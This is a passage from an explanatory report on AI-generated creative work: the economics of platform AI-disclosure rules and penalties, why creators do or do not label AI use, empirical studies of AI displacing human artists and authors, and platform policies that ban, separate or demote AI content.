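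Without a disclosure rule, AI work earns its creator 42*f* + 3 dollars on average, which is more than $20 if *f* is above 0.40. With a rule and a penalty high enough to stop anyone from hiding AI use, it earns 70*f* − 25 dollars, which is more than $20 only if *f* is above 0.64. The penalty has to be about $11 of the post's revenue.

| | Detection alone | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 36% |
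| Unlabelled AI posts, as a share of all posts | 24% | 0% |
| Average profit per creator | $27.44 | $24.46 |
| Average platform revenue per post | $26.81 | $28.09 |

The platform gains from the rule because some creators who switched to AI go back to human work. A creator who switches to AI keeps the $25 she saves on production, but the platform shares the loss if viewers value the post less.

### When does the rule help?

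In the model, the platform gains from required disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI work is so poor that nobody uses it, the rule makes no difference. If it is very good, the rule discourages work that viewers would have enjoyed. In the example above, the platform does better without the rule once AI work is about 36% better than human work.

The best penalty also changes as AI improves. At first the platform sets it high enough that nobody hides AI use. Later it may choose a lower penalty and tolerate some hiding, because deterring all of it would drive away too much good AI work. When AI is good enough to replace human work entirely, the best penalty is zero. With the example's values, creators with *f* above 0.77 would still disclose, because viewers would trust them less if the platform exposed their hidden AI use.

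Creators as a group always lose from the rule. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, under which the rule makes no choice more profitable. Human work earns the same as before, disclosed AI work is labeled every time instead of only when the platform detects it, and hidden AI work now risks a penalty and a loss of trust.

The model measures only transparency and quality for viewers. The rule always improves transparency. When it also reduces the use of AI, average quality rises if AI work is worse than human work and falls if AI work is better.

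These results depend on viewers drawing no conclusion from a missing label. In the example, 37% of the unlabelled posts are AI-made without a disclosure rule, yet viewers treat them all as human. Real viewers are more suspicious. In the newsletter experiment, nearly half of those who saw a real press photo thought AI had made it. If required disclosure made unlabelled posts more believable, human creators would benefit, and creators as a group might gain from the rule.

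In the model, a detector with 60% accuracy also wrongly flags 40% of human posts, but every creator it wrongly flags clears her name on appeal and loses nothing. In practice, a photographer could lose two days of recommendations while she waits for a review.

The platform chooses the penalty but not the accuracy of its detector. Wu, Zhang and Mehra find that once disclosure is compulsory, better detection never raises the platform's profit and sometimes lowers it. If that holds in practice, a platform that cares only about revenue has little reason to improve its detector, so pressure to improve it would have to come from regulators or users.

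### Can a creator wait until Meta catches her?

The model assumes that a creator can't correct her post after the platform detects undisclosed AI use. Meta's December 2026 rule allows such corrections, which weakens her incentive to disclose from the start.

Suppose a post would get 100 views without a label and 80 with one. If Meta catches it unlabelled, it does so immediately, and the post gets views at 30% of the unlabelled rate until the creator adds a label. If she never adds one, disclosing from the start gets her more views on average when the chance of detection is above 29%, as before. If she adds one after a quarter of the post's normal lifespan, she gets 67.5 views, and the break-even chance rises to 62%.

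She does even better if Meta detects the post late. If Meta catches it after it has collected half its views, and she labels it at once, she gets 90 views, compared with 80 if she had disclosed from the start. So she gains by hiding her AI use even if Meta eventually catches every post.

This assumes that a post will draw views at the same rate as before once it is eligible again. Meta promises to restore eligibility but not views, and a clip about yesterday's football match may never recover. Renewed eligibility is worth most for posts that people keep watching for months.

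Meta's warnings before publication reduce the problem of late detection, but a creator who gets no warning can infer that her post is less likely to be caught. Suppose Meta warns creators about 50 of 100 undisclosed AI posts and later catches 10 of the other 50. It detects 60% overall, but a creator who sees no warning has only a 20% chance of being caught. She might therefore label only the posts that trigger a warning.

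Penalties for repeat offenders can make disclosure the better choice. Suppose a third detection cuts views on an account's next 30 posts from 80 to 30 each. The account loses 1,500 views, or 500 per detection. Even with the chance to correct each post, the break-even chance of detection falls from 62% to about 4%, so an account that expects to keep posting gains by disclosing unless detection is very rare.

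That penalty has weaknesses too. A creator might wait until her second detection to start labelling, because the penalty applies only from the third. If correcting a post removes the infraction, she may never reach a third. The operator of a new automated account has little to lose and can start again under another name.

The penalty also has little effect on a creator whose views come mostly from followers, because Meta only limits recommendations, and followers may still see the post, according to EconoTimes. If 85% of her views come from followers, the penalty can reduce her views by at most 15%. If labeling her posts would reduce her views by 20%, she gets more views by hiding her AI use even if Meta catches every post, unless her followers find out and stop trusting her. For creators like her, the followers' reaction probably matters more than Meta's.

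Hutchinson quotes Instagram as saying that the update "should result in more labeling". That seems likely, because creators previously had much less to lose by not disclosing AI use. But much of the new labelling may come after the AI use is detected, when many people have already seen the post without a label.

### What do creators do in practice?

The automated TikTok accounts of 2025 had almost no reason to fear detection, because TikTok itself labelled only 1.4% of their posts. At that rate, even if detection reduced reach by 70%, operators would gain by disclosing only if the label itself reduced it by less than 1%. This calculation predicts very little labelling, but the operators disclosed AI on 42% of posts.

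The label may have done operators almost no harm, since Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between labels and reach. Even a small benefit, such as attracting viewers who search for AI clips, could then make disclosure worthwhile. Some operators may also just have wanted to follow the rules.

Only one account in ten labelled every post. Of the accounts that labelled any posts, 29% labelled more than 90% of them and 23% labelled less than 10%. Differences in AI use can't explain much of this inconsistency, because nearly everything these accounts posted was AI-made. It seems more likely that they were careless or were testing how labels affect reach.

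Research on freelancers gives better evidence of how people reason about disclosure, although freelancers answer to a client rather than an audience. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 other freelancers and 145 clients. The most common practice was to disclose AI use only if the client asked.

Nearly two thirds of the freelancers thought that clients could usually recognise AI work. In the break-even calculation, a high chance of detection is a reason to disclose. Some freelancers instead saw no need to disclose, because they assumed that a client who could see the AI use and didn't complain had accepted it. One called this "a silent 'yes'". The clients were much less sure that they could recognise AI work, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5, and generally preferred freelancers to disclose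 it without being asked.

Rules against AI didn't close this gap. Clients were more likely to demand disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned AI, but freelancers were more forthcoming when the policy encouraged it. The freelancers' behavior makes sense, since they have little to lose by admitting to something the client likes.

Fang and Lee's *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) draws on earlier research to list many of the same considerations, including the chance of detection, the penalty and how readers are expected to react. It also lists how much the AI contributed, how common disclosure is among other writers, and whether the writer thinks hiding AI use is wrong. Writers may disclose even when they lose by it because they value honesty, or may not think of disclosing because they see nobody else do it.

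### When light AI use looks like full generation

Honest creators also have reason not to disclose AI use, because viewers may think AI did much more than it did. One creator interviewed in LeeYouk, who made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine, used generative fill to make pictures fit the page. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and didn't disclose it, fearing that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another artist described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. Such creators had good reason to worry, because even tiny Photoshop edits could trigger Instagram's early "Made with AI" label.

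People outside the creative professions have similar concerns. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) was willing to admit using AI "if I clarified the limited extent to which it was used". Others feared that a simple label would suggest they hadn't done any work.

Using the same label for all AI use can push creators who use AI lightly to hide it. Suppose viewers would like a post 5% less if they knew AI had retouched it, and 40% less if they knew AI had made all of it. If half of the labelled posts are of each kind and viewers can't tell them apart, they like every labelled post about 22.5% less. If viewers like a post 70% less when they detect undisclosed AI use, a retoucher gains by disclosing only when the chance of detection is above 32%, up from 7% if the label had specified retouching. If many retouchers then stop labelling, viewers learn that a label usually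 means full generation, and they like the remaining retouchers' labelled posts even less.

Exempting minor edits, as Meta does, spares many retouchers this problem. It doesn't help creators whose AI use goes beyond minor edits but is still a small part of the work, such as an illustrator who draws her characters by hand and generates realistic backgrounds with AI.

Admitting to AI use also harms some creators more than others. Earlier research cited by Hwang and colleagues suggests that people judge novices more harshly for apparent AI use, while experienced workers can sometimes present it as a sign of efficiency. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes that new artists without a recognisable style are also more likely to be accused of using AI. It cites a poll in which 99% of visual artists disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Other creators' opinions can therefore matter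 as much as viewers', and creators interviewed for *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) worried that AI use would make them look less competent to their peers.

More detailed disclosure could distinguish creators who used AI to retouch a picture from those who generated the whole picture. In LeeYouk's test of a detailed disclosure system, 15 creators acted as a magazine editor and described how AI had been used in three pictures. Eleven thought the effort of disclosing added credibility, but eight said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. Seven worried that others would reuse their prompts.

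The work on the three posts took a median of 17 minutes, which is manageable for a weekly magazine but not for someone who posts ten times a day. The descriptions were also sometimes inaccurate. For the same retouched photograph of a gravesite, six creators chose "color recalibration", three chose "visual enhancement", and two said AI had cleaned up the audio, although the photograph had none.

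## Does AI work displace human creators?

AI work has taken sales and attention from human creators in some markets. It has also attracted new customers, but much of the new revenue has gone to people other than the creators who lost out.

AI work can crowd out human creators in four ways. Suppose an illustrator posts her drawings online and sells prints of them. Fewer people may look at her posts (lost attention), or fewer may buy a print (lost sales). She may then draw less (lower output) or stop altogether (exit). One loss doesn't always lead to the next. An artist with loyal buyers can lose half of her casual viewers and still sell as many prints as before. An artist whose sales fall may draw more to make up for it.

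### How do researchers measure displacement?

Sales go up and down for many reasons, so a fall after AI arrives doesn't prove that AI caused it. Economists compare the affected group with a similar one that AI barely touched. Suppose illustrators sold 100 prints a month before an AI tool came out and 90 afterwards, while comic artists, whom the tool hardly affected, went from 50 to 55. Comic artists' sales grew by 10%, so illustrators would probably have sold about 110 prints without the tool. They sold 90, which is 18% less.

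Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which researchers check by comparing them in earlier months. It can also mislead if AI affects the comparison group. If customers switched from illustrations to comics, the growth in comics would make the illustrators' loss look bigger than it was.

### A stock-image site that opened to AI

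The best evidence on lost sales comes from a large stock-image marketplace, where journalists, bloggers and businesses license pictures. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. It barred AI-generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns, which created a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a small market and compared about 1,450 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as "Starbucks".

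They have since revised their estimates. The newest are in the abstract of a talk that Goldberg gave in May 2026, on the page of the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| | All images | Non-AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Suppose a market would have had 100 sales without AI, all of human work. With AI, it has 182 sales, 72 of human work and 110 of AI images. This example simplifies the estimates, because each percentage is an average over many markets. AI transformed some markets much more than others, so the figures may not add up this way in any one of them.

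By the same rough arithmetic, if non-AI sales fell to 72 and the number of non-AI artists to 71, average sales per artist hardly changed. But output fell only to 85, so the remaining artists uploaded about 20% more images each, on average. Their individual sales may well have fallen, since the artists who left had probably sold less than average.

An "active" non-AI artist is one who uploads at least one non-AI image in a given month, so the 29% fall includes people who switched entirely to AI or took a few months off. It doesn't show that 29% of the artists gave up their profession. Some of the fall also came before the new policy started, in response to its announcement six months earlier.

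The smaller supply of human images probably doesn't fully explain the fall in human sales. Non-AI sales fell by more than non-AI output, so sales per image fell by about 15%. In the 2025 version, the share of new non-AI images that sold also fell, although their measured quality did not. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers were choosing AI images instead.

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model would rate the sold one higher about 72% of the time. A high score means only that a picture resembles what buyers used to want. Non-AI images improved slightly on this measure, probably because weaker sellers left. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says that artists who were already less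 competitive are "being squeezed out of this platform".

In 2025, Goldberg and Lam reported that AI images made the selection more varied. The abstract of the study's 2026 version stresses that AI images cluster together, which may limit their value to buyers. Both can be true, because a thousand similar pictures of a glowing tennis ball in space would widen the range if nothing like them were already on sale, but a buyer would gain little from having all thousand. Human artists responded to AI images by moving into niches where their pictures had less competition.

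In the 2025 estimates, non-AI output also fell more in markets for pictures without people (about 23%) than in markets for pictures with them (17%). Sellers need permission from any recognisable person in a picture, which may have protected photographers who work with models.

The study has two main weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam didn't have the site's sales records, so they checked only whether each image had ever sold. An image that sold fifty times counts the same as one that sold once, so the study could have missed a collapse in the earnings of a few bestsellers. The comparison group was also different. Before AI arrived, 82% of new images in the branded markets sold, compared with only 24% in the ordinary markets. The two groups had followed similar trends, though, and the results changed little when the researchers gave more weight to the branded markets whose images least resembled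 those in the ordinary markets.

Everything on the site sells at the same price. Artists receive 33% of it, so a download on a $30 plan for ten images earns the artist $1. If that rate stayed the same, 28% fewer sales would mean about 28% less income from non-AI images. This is an inference, because the study did not measure artists' earnings.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Attention and output are easier to track on Pixiv, an art site for anime and manga styles where most work is free to view. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at these styles. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic has to keep a character's hair and clothes consistent from panel to panel, and the tool changed these details with each image, even when the prompt was the same.

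*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used this difference to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of these creators went on to post mainly AI work. In the six months from October 2022, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The average illustrator had posted about one and a half pictures a month, so this is roughly one picture fewer every six months.

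The fall in uploads was larger among illustrators with more at stake. Those who regularly linked to places where they sold subscriptions or books cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. The most productive 1% cut theirs by about 15%, but the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that AI may have helped some of the less productive illustrators with sketches or finishing touches.

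These figures leave out most creators who quit. The data cover each creator only from their first month of posting to their last, so someone who quit in October 2022 drops out instead of counting as zero uploads. The 10.1% therefore measures the fall in output among people who were still posting, and the total loss of human work could be larger.

Attention to illustrations fell more than output did. Viewers on Pixiv can save a picture by bookmarking it, and each bookmark is dated. After the launch, illustrations received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer bookmarks per post than the trend in comics would predict. Bookmarks matter to creators who hope to turn viewers into paying subscribers, but the study has no income data.

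The size of this fall is uncertain because a small shift in viewers' tastes from illustrations to comics could explain part of the gap between them. Pixiv has far more illustrations than comics, and over the whole period illustrations received nearly seven times as many bookmarks. If only 2% of those bookmarks had moved to comics, comics would have gained about 14%, and illustrations would appear to have done about 14% worse than comics. Bookmarks on illustrations and comics had also diverged shortly before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comic fair in August.

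Better evidence that AI competition mattered comes from differences between franchises. Much of the work on Pixiv is fan art. The game *Genshin Impact* attracted a great many AI pictures, while the detective series *Detective Conan* attracted almost none. Kim and colleagues divided the number of new AI illustrations in each franchise by its monthly number of illustrations before the launch. Their estimates imply that where this ratio was 0.5, bookmarks per illustration fell by about 45% more than where it was zero.

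Uploads fell by only about 7% more, and the link is weak enough that it could be chance. Some artists may have kept drawing their favourite characters for smaller audiences. Others tried to avoid the AI work. The illustrators whose usual tags attracted the most AI work cut their use of such tags from about 20% of the time to about 18%. Those who worked on the most crowded franchises also began to draw characters from a slightly wider range of series.

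AI illustrations had this effect without being better than the others. Among established creators' illustrations less than three months old, those made with AI averaged 63 bookmarks a month, while the others averaged 75. But newcomers who used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, ten times as many as the average established illustrator.

### Cheaper commissions in China

The same image generator seems to have helped artists in another market. On 6 October 2022, three days after the launch, hackers leaked the NovelAI model, and it spread quickly on Chinese social media. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied the model's effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post a description and a budget and choose an artist. They compared orders for full-body anime portraits, which the model was good at, with orders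 for wallpapers, which it was not good at.

Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. These figures can't all be right, because if prices fell to 36% of their old level and orders rose to 221%, revenue would have fallen to about 80% of its old level. The mistake comes from reading coefficients on a logarithmic scale as percentages, which only works for small changes. A coefficient β corresponds to a change of 100 × (*e*^β − 1) percent, and the table shows the converted figures.

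| | All orders, as reported | All orders, converted | Orders completed by established artists, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | −40% |
| Number of orders | +121% | +235% | +222% |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | +93% |

Cheaper pictures brought in many more customers. Most of the extra orders came from individuals who wanted a picture for their own use. Prices for commercial work fell only slightly. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97% of the portrait orders that followed, so newcomers with AI tools didn't take over this market. Zhang and colleagues think this is because customers ask for revisions, which the model couldn't make without an artist.

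Established artists nearly doubled their revenue as a group, but the study counts their earnings together, so this doesn't mean that each of them gained. Suppose two established artists each used to complete ten portraits a month at $100 each, and the price then fell to $60. The one who still draws every portrait by hand and can't work any faster now earns $600 a month instead of $1,000, while the one who uses AI to finish 32 portraits earns $1,920.

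The evidence is also more limited than the precise published estimates suggest. It covers only two kinds of picture and ends in February 2023. Anything else that raised demand for anime portraits that autumn would look like an effect of AI. The revenue figures are estimates of what artists received, based on the lower end of each customer's budget.

The findings from Pixiv and Mihuashi are compatible. On Pixiv, AI pictures competed with human ones for viewers who wanted something to enjoy. Mihuashi's customers wanted a picture of their own character, so they still had to hire someone, and many more of them could now afford to.

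### Did artists' earnings fall?

Studies of one platform can't show what happens to people's total income, because an illustrator who loses bookmarks on Pixiv may find work elsewhere. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) instead uses US employment and census data from 2017 to 2024. It ranks artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compares how higher- and lower-ranked occupations fared after ChatGPT came out.

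Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall through 2023. Most estimates were close to zero and some were slightly positive. Employment in these occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some calculations but not others.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay, but much weaker evidence that no artist lost income. Average earnings can even rise when people are pushed out of the profession. If three illustrators earn $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, their average is $40,000. If the lowest earner leaves, the average rises to $50,000 without anyone getting a raise. One would expect slower employment growth if artists were being pushed out.

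The ranking is also a poor guide to the threat from image generators, because it measures exposure to software that writes text. An illustrator's work may be hard for a language model but easy for an image model. If the study ranked some of the occupations most affected by AI as less exposed, it would tend to underestimate the effect on pay.

### Novelists

The most recent sales evidence comes from self-published novels. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 novels released on Amazon since January 2023 and matched them to daily sales up to June 2026. In 20% of the books, the detector found AI text in more than a quarter of the passages. These books made up 12.1% of sales in the first three months after release, so on average they sold much less than the other books. But their share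 of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026.

The main result is that revenue per selling book fell by 54% between early 2023 and early 2026, as the number of books selling rose to 19.2 times its earlier level and total revenue to only 8.9 times. But the sample contains no books from before 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, whereas later quarters include many that had been out for two or three years and had presumably passed their peak. Revenue per book would probably have fallen in such a sample even without AI.

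Chakrabarty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking at books at the same age, counting each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The drop can't simply come from poorly selling AI books lowering the average, because this comparison leaves them out.

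AI may not have caused the fall in revenue per book. It rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before dropping below its 2023 level. Human authors earned more per book in only one genre (fantasy, supernatural and horror), where revenue rose by 35%. AI had spread to that genre last and least, which is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones. But a surge in demand for fantasy could also explain the increase. Human authors' books also held fewer of the top sales ranks where AI books were more common, and the difference was larger in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

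Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. But Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that authors who had been active before language models spread were releasing more books than before, and that their output of non-AI books was stable. An earlier abstract by Reimers and Waldfogel went further and concluded that AI "has not displaced" these authors, but the latest abstract omits that phrase.

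Writers' output can hold steady while their income falls. A novelist who earns $3,000 from a book instead of $5,000 may keep writing because she enjoys it or has no better way to make a living. On current evidence, established authors as a group haven't stopped writing, but each new self-published novel tends to earn less than it would have a few years ago. The two findings may also differ because Reimers and Waldfogel studied e-books in general and measured their popularity mainly by how many readers had rated them.

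### Video creators and musicians

The AI share of a video feed gives a rough idea of how much attention human creators could lose. In 2025, AI clips made up 21% of what YouTube showed to a new account set up by Kapwing. Compared with a feed of only human clips, that share would leave human creators with as many views as before only if people watched about 27% more clips in total. Short-video viewing may have grown by that much, but not necessarily because of AI clips. We can't work out human creators' losses from the 21% without knowing how much people would have watched otherwise.

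Most video creators had little advertising income to lose. *After One-Click Video* (2026) cites 2018 research in which the most popular 3% of YouTube channels received over 85% of the views. Among creators hoping for advertising income, only about 3.5% could earn enough from it to reach the US poverty line. Any loss of advertising income is therefore likely to fall mostly on a small group of successful channels, while other creators would mainly lose viewers.

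Competition can reduce pay per view without any AI. The same paper describes a creator whose pay from TikTok's fixed creator fund fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined. This is one person's report from before AI video became common, but AI accounts that qualified for such a fund would lower pay per view in the same way.

Deezer reports that AI tracks account for 1 to 3% of streams on its music service. Even if every one of those streams had replaced a human track, human musicians would so far have lost no more than 3% of their plays there, and the true loss is probably much smaller because Deezer judged most streams of AI tracks to be fraudulent. These figures don't cover composers of background music for advertisements and videos, whose customers may now generate a tune themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues expect music to follow the same path as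 novels, but their data cover only books.

### Did the people who lost also gain?

AI work mostly did not displace human creators on the stock-image site. If a market would have had 100 active artists without AI, the 2026 estimates imply that it had 147 with AI. Of these, 71 uploaded at least some non-AI images and 76 uploaded only AI images. At most 29 of the 76 could have switched from non-AI work, so at least 47 must have been new to that market. For every 100 sales the market would have had without AI, the artists who would have been there anyway lost 28, while AI images made 110. As a group, those artists would have needed about a quarter of the AI sales to make up for their loss. Some of them surely made some of those sales, but those who kept working without AI made none.

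The split was sharper on Pixiv. People who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the AI illustrations, while hardly any established creators switched. Pixiv earns money from advertising, subscriptions and a 10% commission on creators' sales, so AI users may raise its revenue even if they draw viewers away from human artists, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Mihuashi is the main counterexample, since almost all the extra revenue went to established artists. But a disproportionate share probably went to those willing to use AI or take many small orders.

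A few novelists gained a lot from using AI. The most successful pen name in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data brought in $1.7 million in a year, before Amazon's commission, from eight books with substantial AI text. Many other authors in the data tried AI and didn't publish more afterwards. Some of the AI users had already been publishing before they used it, so the market is partly divided between established authors who use AI and those who don't.

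The divide between authors who use AI and those who don't may be hard to close. The January 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, cites a survey of 1,229 authors. In 2025, 45% used AI to help with their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to. More than three quarters of those who didn't use it thought it was unethical, so advising them to make up their losses by adopting AI is not much help. The survey doesn't show which group earned more.

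Buyers gained more clearly. They bought many more stock images, and Mihuashi's customers paid much less for a portrait. Readers have more books to choose from, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books have made them only modestly better off.

### Predictions of a vanishing middle class

Some of the most pessimistic predictions about creators' future come from models rather than measurements. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) predicts that AI will shrink the middle of the creative professions. In their model, AI can make anything up to a certain quality at almost no cost. Creators far above that level can charge a premium for work that AI can't match. Those just above it have high costs and only a slight advantage, so they switch to AI or leave.

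The argument is plausible, but the accompanying simulation is weak evidence of how many creators will survive. It contains 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, and the researchers chose its settings so that some of the humans would survive and others wouldn't. The theory also assumes a fixed limit on AI's quality. If that limit keeps rising, creators who are above it today may later fall below it.

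Existing data don't clearly show that mid-skill creators are disappearing. On the stock-image site, weaker sellers seem to have been the ones who left. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators cut back most, while the least productive half posted more. Neither study measured skill directly, so mid-skill creators could still be disappearing.

*After One-Click Video* also simulates a free video platform over one year. The platform stays stable when creators produce as much as in the past, but when AI multiplies their output, users and advertising revenue eventually decline while the cost of handling all the videos rises. Human creators would then have less advertising money to share, even if AI clips took no viewers from them directly. This result is a warning about what could happen, and the size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions.

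### What can early image markets show about 2026?

The early studies show that cheap AI work can take attention and sales from human work even when it is no better, and that the effect is strongest where the two are close substitutes. These findings should still hold, but the percentages are much less likely to, because both the tools and the markets have changed.

Comic artists were relatively safe in 2022 because the image generator couldn't draw the same character twice. The recurring characters in today's AI videos suggest that this protection has weakened considerably. Mihuashi's artists benefited from customers who wanted revisions, but image tools have become much better at making them, so a customer who once needed an artist to fix the hands may now be able to use the software instead.

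Stock-image buyers can also generate a picture themselves instead of licensing one. Goldberg and Lam thought this was unlikely to matter much on the site they studied, because buyers pay partly for assurance about copyright. If buyers have since become more willing to do without it, total sales could fall, and sellers of AI images would lose customers along with photographers.

Buyers of stock images also have little reason to care who made them. Someone who needs a picture of a petrol station for an article wants one that fits, and the site's AI labels didn't stop AI images from selling. People who follow an illustrator or video creator often care about her as a person, so she may keep more of her audience than a stock photographer would. She could still miss out on new followers, which would take years to show up in her income.

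These effects will be harder to measure from now on. The early studies worked because AI arrived suddenly and there was a similar group of creators, almost unaffected by it, to use for comparison. By 2026, few such groups remain. If AI reduces the income of illustrators and comic artists by the same 20%, a comparison between them will show no effect.

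## What changes when a platform bans, separates or stops paying AI work?

A platform can ban AI work, separate it from human work, allow it but stop recommending or paying for it, or treat it the same as human work. Many platforms combine these policies. The policies differ in how much they protect human creators and in what happens to a creator whose work the platform mistakes for AI.

| Policy | Can people find AI work? | Can it earn money? | What a creator loses if the platform mistakes her work for AI |
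|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No | No | Her place on the platform |
| Separate listing or filter | Yes, unless they filter it out | Yes | Viewers who avoid AI |
| No recommendation | Yes, if they look for it | Yes, but less | Most new listeners or viewers |
| No payment | Yes | No | Her income from the platform |
| Equal terms | Yes | Yes | At most, some trust if there is a label |

### The policies in use

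Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned AI music in January 2026. The rule, reproduced by Rolling Stone UK, covers anything "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". The streaming service Tidal announced a ban in November. It promised that musicians' work won't be "buried under tracks no one asked for" (Morales, 2026, *Tidal to ban AI-generated music and remove more than 27 million tracks*).

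Pixiv has instead separated AI work since October 2022. It asks uploaders to declare AI pictures, lets users filter them out of searches and ranks them separately, according to *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies*, a supplement to a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose. Separation didn't prevent the fall in illustrators' uploads that Kim and colleagues found after AI pictures arrived, though uploads might have fallen further without it.

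Separation can also apply to one part of a service. In August 2026, the Australian music industry body ARIA decided to remove AI tracks from its charts, while streaming services kept carrying them, as Barnett (2026) reports in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*. A chart contains few songs, so its compilers can check doubtful ones by hand. In late 2025, TikTok and Pinterest added settings that let viewers see less AI content, but not remove all of it.

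Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. Listeners can still search for them, but Wendel describes a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will hide them from search results too. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI tracks but withholds royalties for fraudulent ones. It says any wider removal or loss of payment would need "careful consideration".

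Spotify has also demoted 50 million "slop and spam" tracks by taking them out of its recommendations, without necessarily deleting them, according to Holt (2026) in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos don't qualify for payment under its partner programme, which shares advertising income with creators, but a creator who uses AI to make something original can still earn.

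DeviantArt comes closest to treating AI and human art equally. It requires a label on AI art but otherwise admits it alongside human work, and it runs its own image generator, DreamUp. Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art, also permits labelled AI work but hides it from search and shop pages, which amounts to a ban for anyone hoping to sell.

### How artists reacted to a ban and to an AI tool

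In early 2023, two Chinese art platforms took opposite positions on AI. On 22 February, the illustration site Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated pictures and said it would review existing uploads. On 6 March, Lofter, a larger site for fan art, photography and writing, launched a tool that generated profile pictures from written prompts. Lofter said it hadn't trained the tool on its users' work, but many artists were angry. It withdrew the tool after two days and apologised twice.

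Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, used these events to study how artists respond to a platform's stance on AI. They compared artists at the same stage of membership, because activity changes the longer people belong to a site.

For example, artists who joined Lofter 12 months before the launch were in roughly their thirteenth month on the site during the first month after it. Artists who joined 15 to 19 months before the launch reached their thirteenth month while Lofter still had no AI tool. If the newer members posted less in their thirteenth month than the older members did, the launch is a likely reason. The researchers repeated this for dozens of monthly groups and dropped the comparisons that failed a statistical check. The main comparison covered 140,061 artists on Lofter and 24,178 on Graffiti Kingdom.

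Posting fell on Lofter and rose on Graffiti Kingdom, but the size of the change depends on the measure. The study mainly uses the logarithm of one plus an artist's monthly posts. Most artists post little or nothing in a given month, so this measure can understate a change in the total number of posts. Another model, in the appendix, estimates the change in the number of posts directly. The table converts both sets of estimates into percentages.

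| Month after the decision | Lofter, posts plus one | Lofter, posts | Graffiti Kingdom, posts plus one | Graffiti Kingdom, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −9% | −23% | +1.7% | +19% |
| Second | −16% | −45% | +1.5% | +13% |
| Third | −16% | −44% | +0.6% (could be chance) | −7% (could be chance) |

Lofter's loss is more certain than the benefit of the ban. The loss appears in every version of the analysis and lasted at least six months. *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), the Marketing Science Institute's summary of a talk by Fu, says the benefit lasted about two months, but a six-month analysis in the appendix finds slightly higher posting in all six months. The two analyses use different comparison groups, and the effect is small enough that the choice of group matters.

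Huang and colleagues argue that artists were responding to a signal, because they infer from a platform's decision what role it expects AI to play, how committed it is to human creators and how much AI competition they will face there. This would explain why a tool that existed for two days could reduce posting for six months. Once the tool was gone, artists could object only to what its launch had suggested about Lofter's plans.

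The artists' complaints give this account weaker support. According to the Marketing Science Institute, only 7% concerned the tool itself and the rest expressed wider worries. But some of the rest were posts that attacked AI in general without mentioning Lofter, so they don't show that Lofter's decision caused the artists' worry.

A related weakness is that the method compares artists at the same stage of membership but at different dates, so any bad news about AI in March 2023 could look like an effect of Lofter's tool. However, such news should also have reduced posting on Graffiti Kingdom, and posting there rose.

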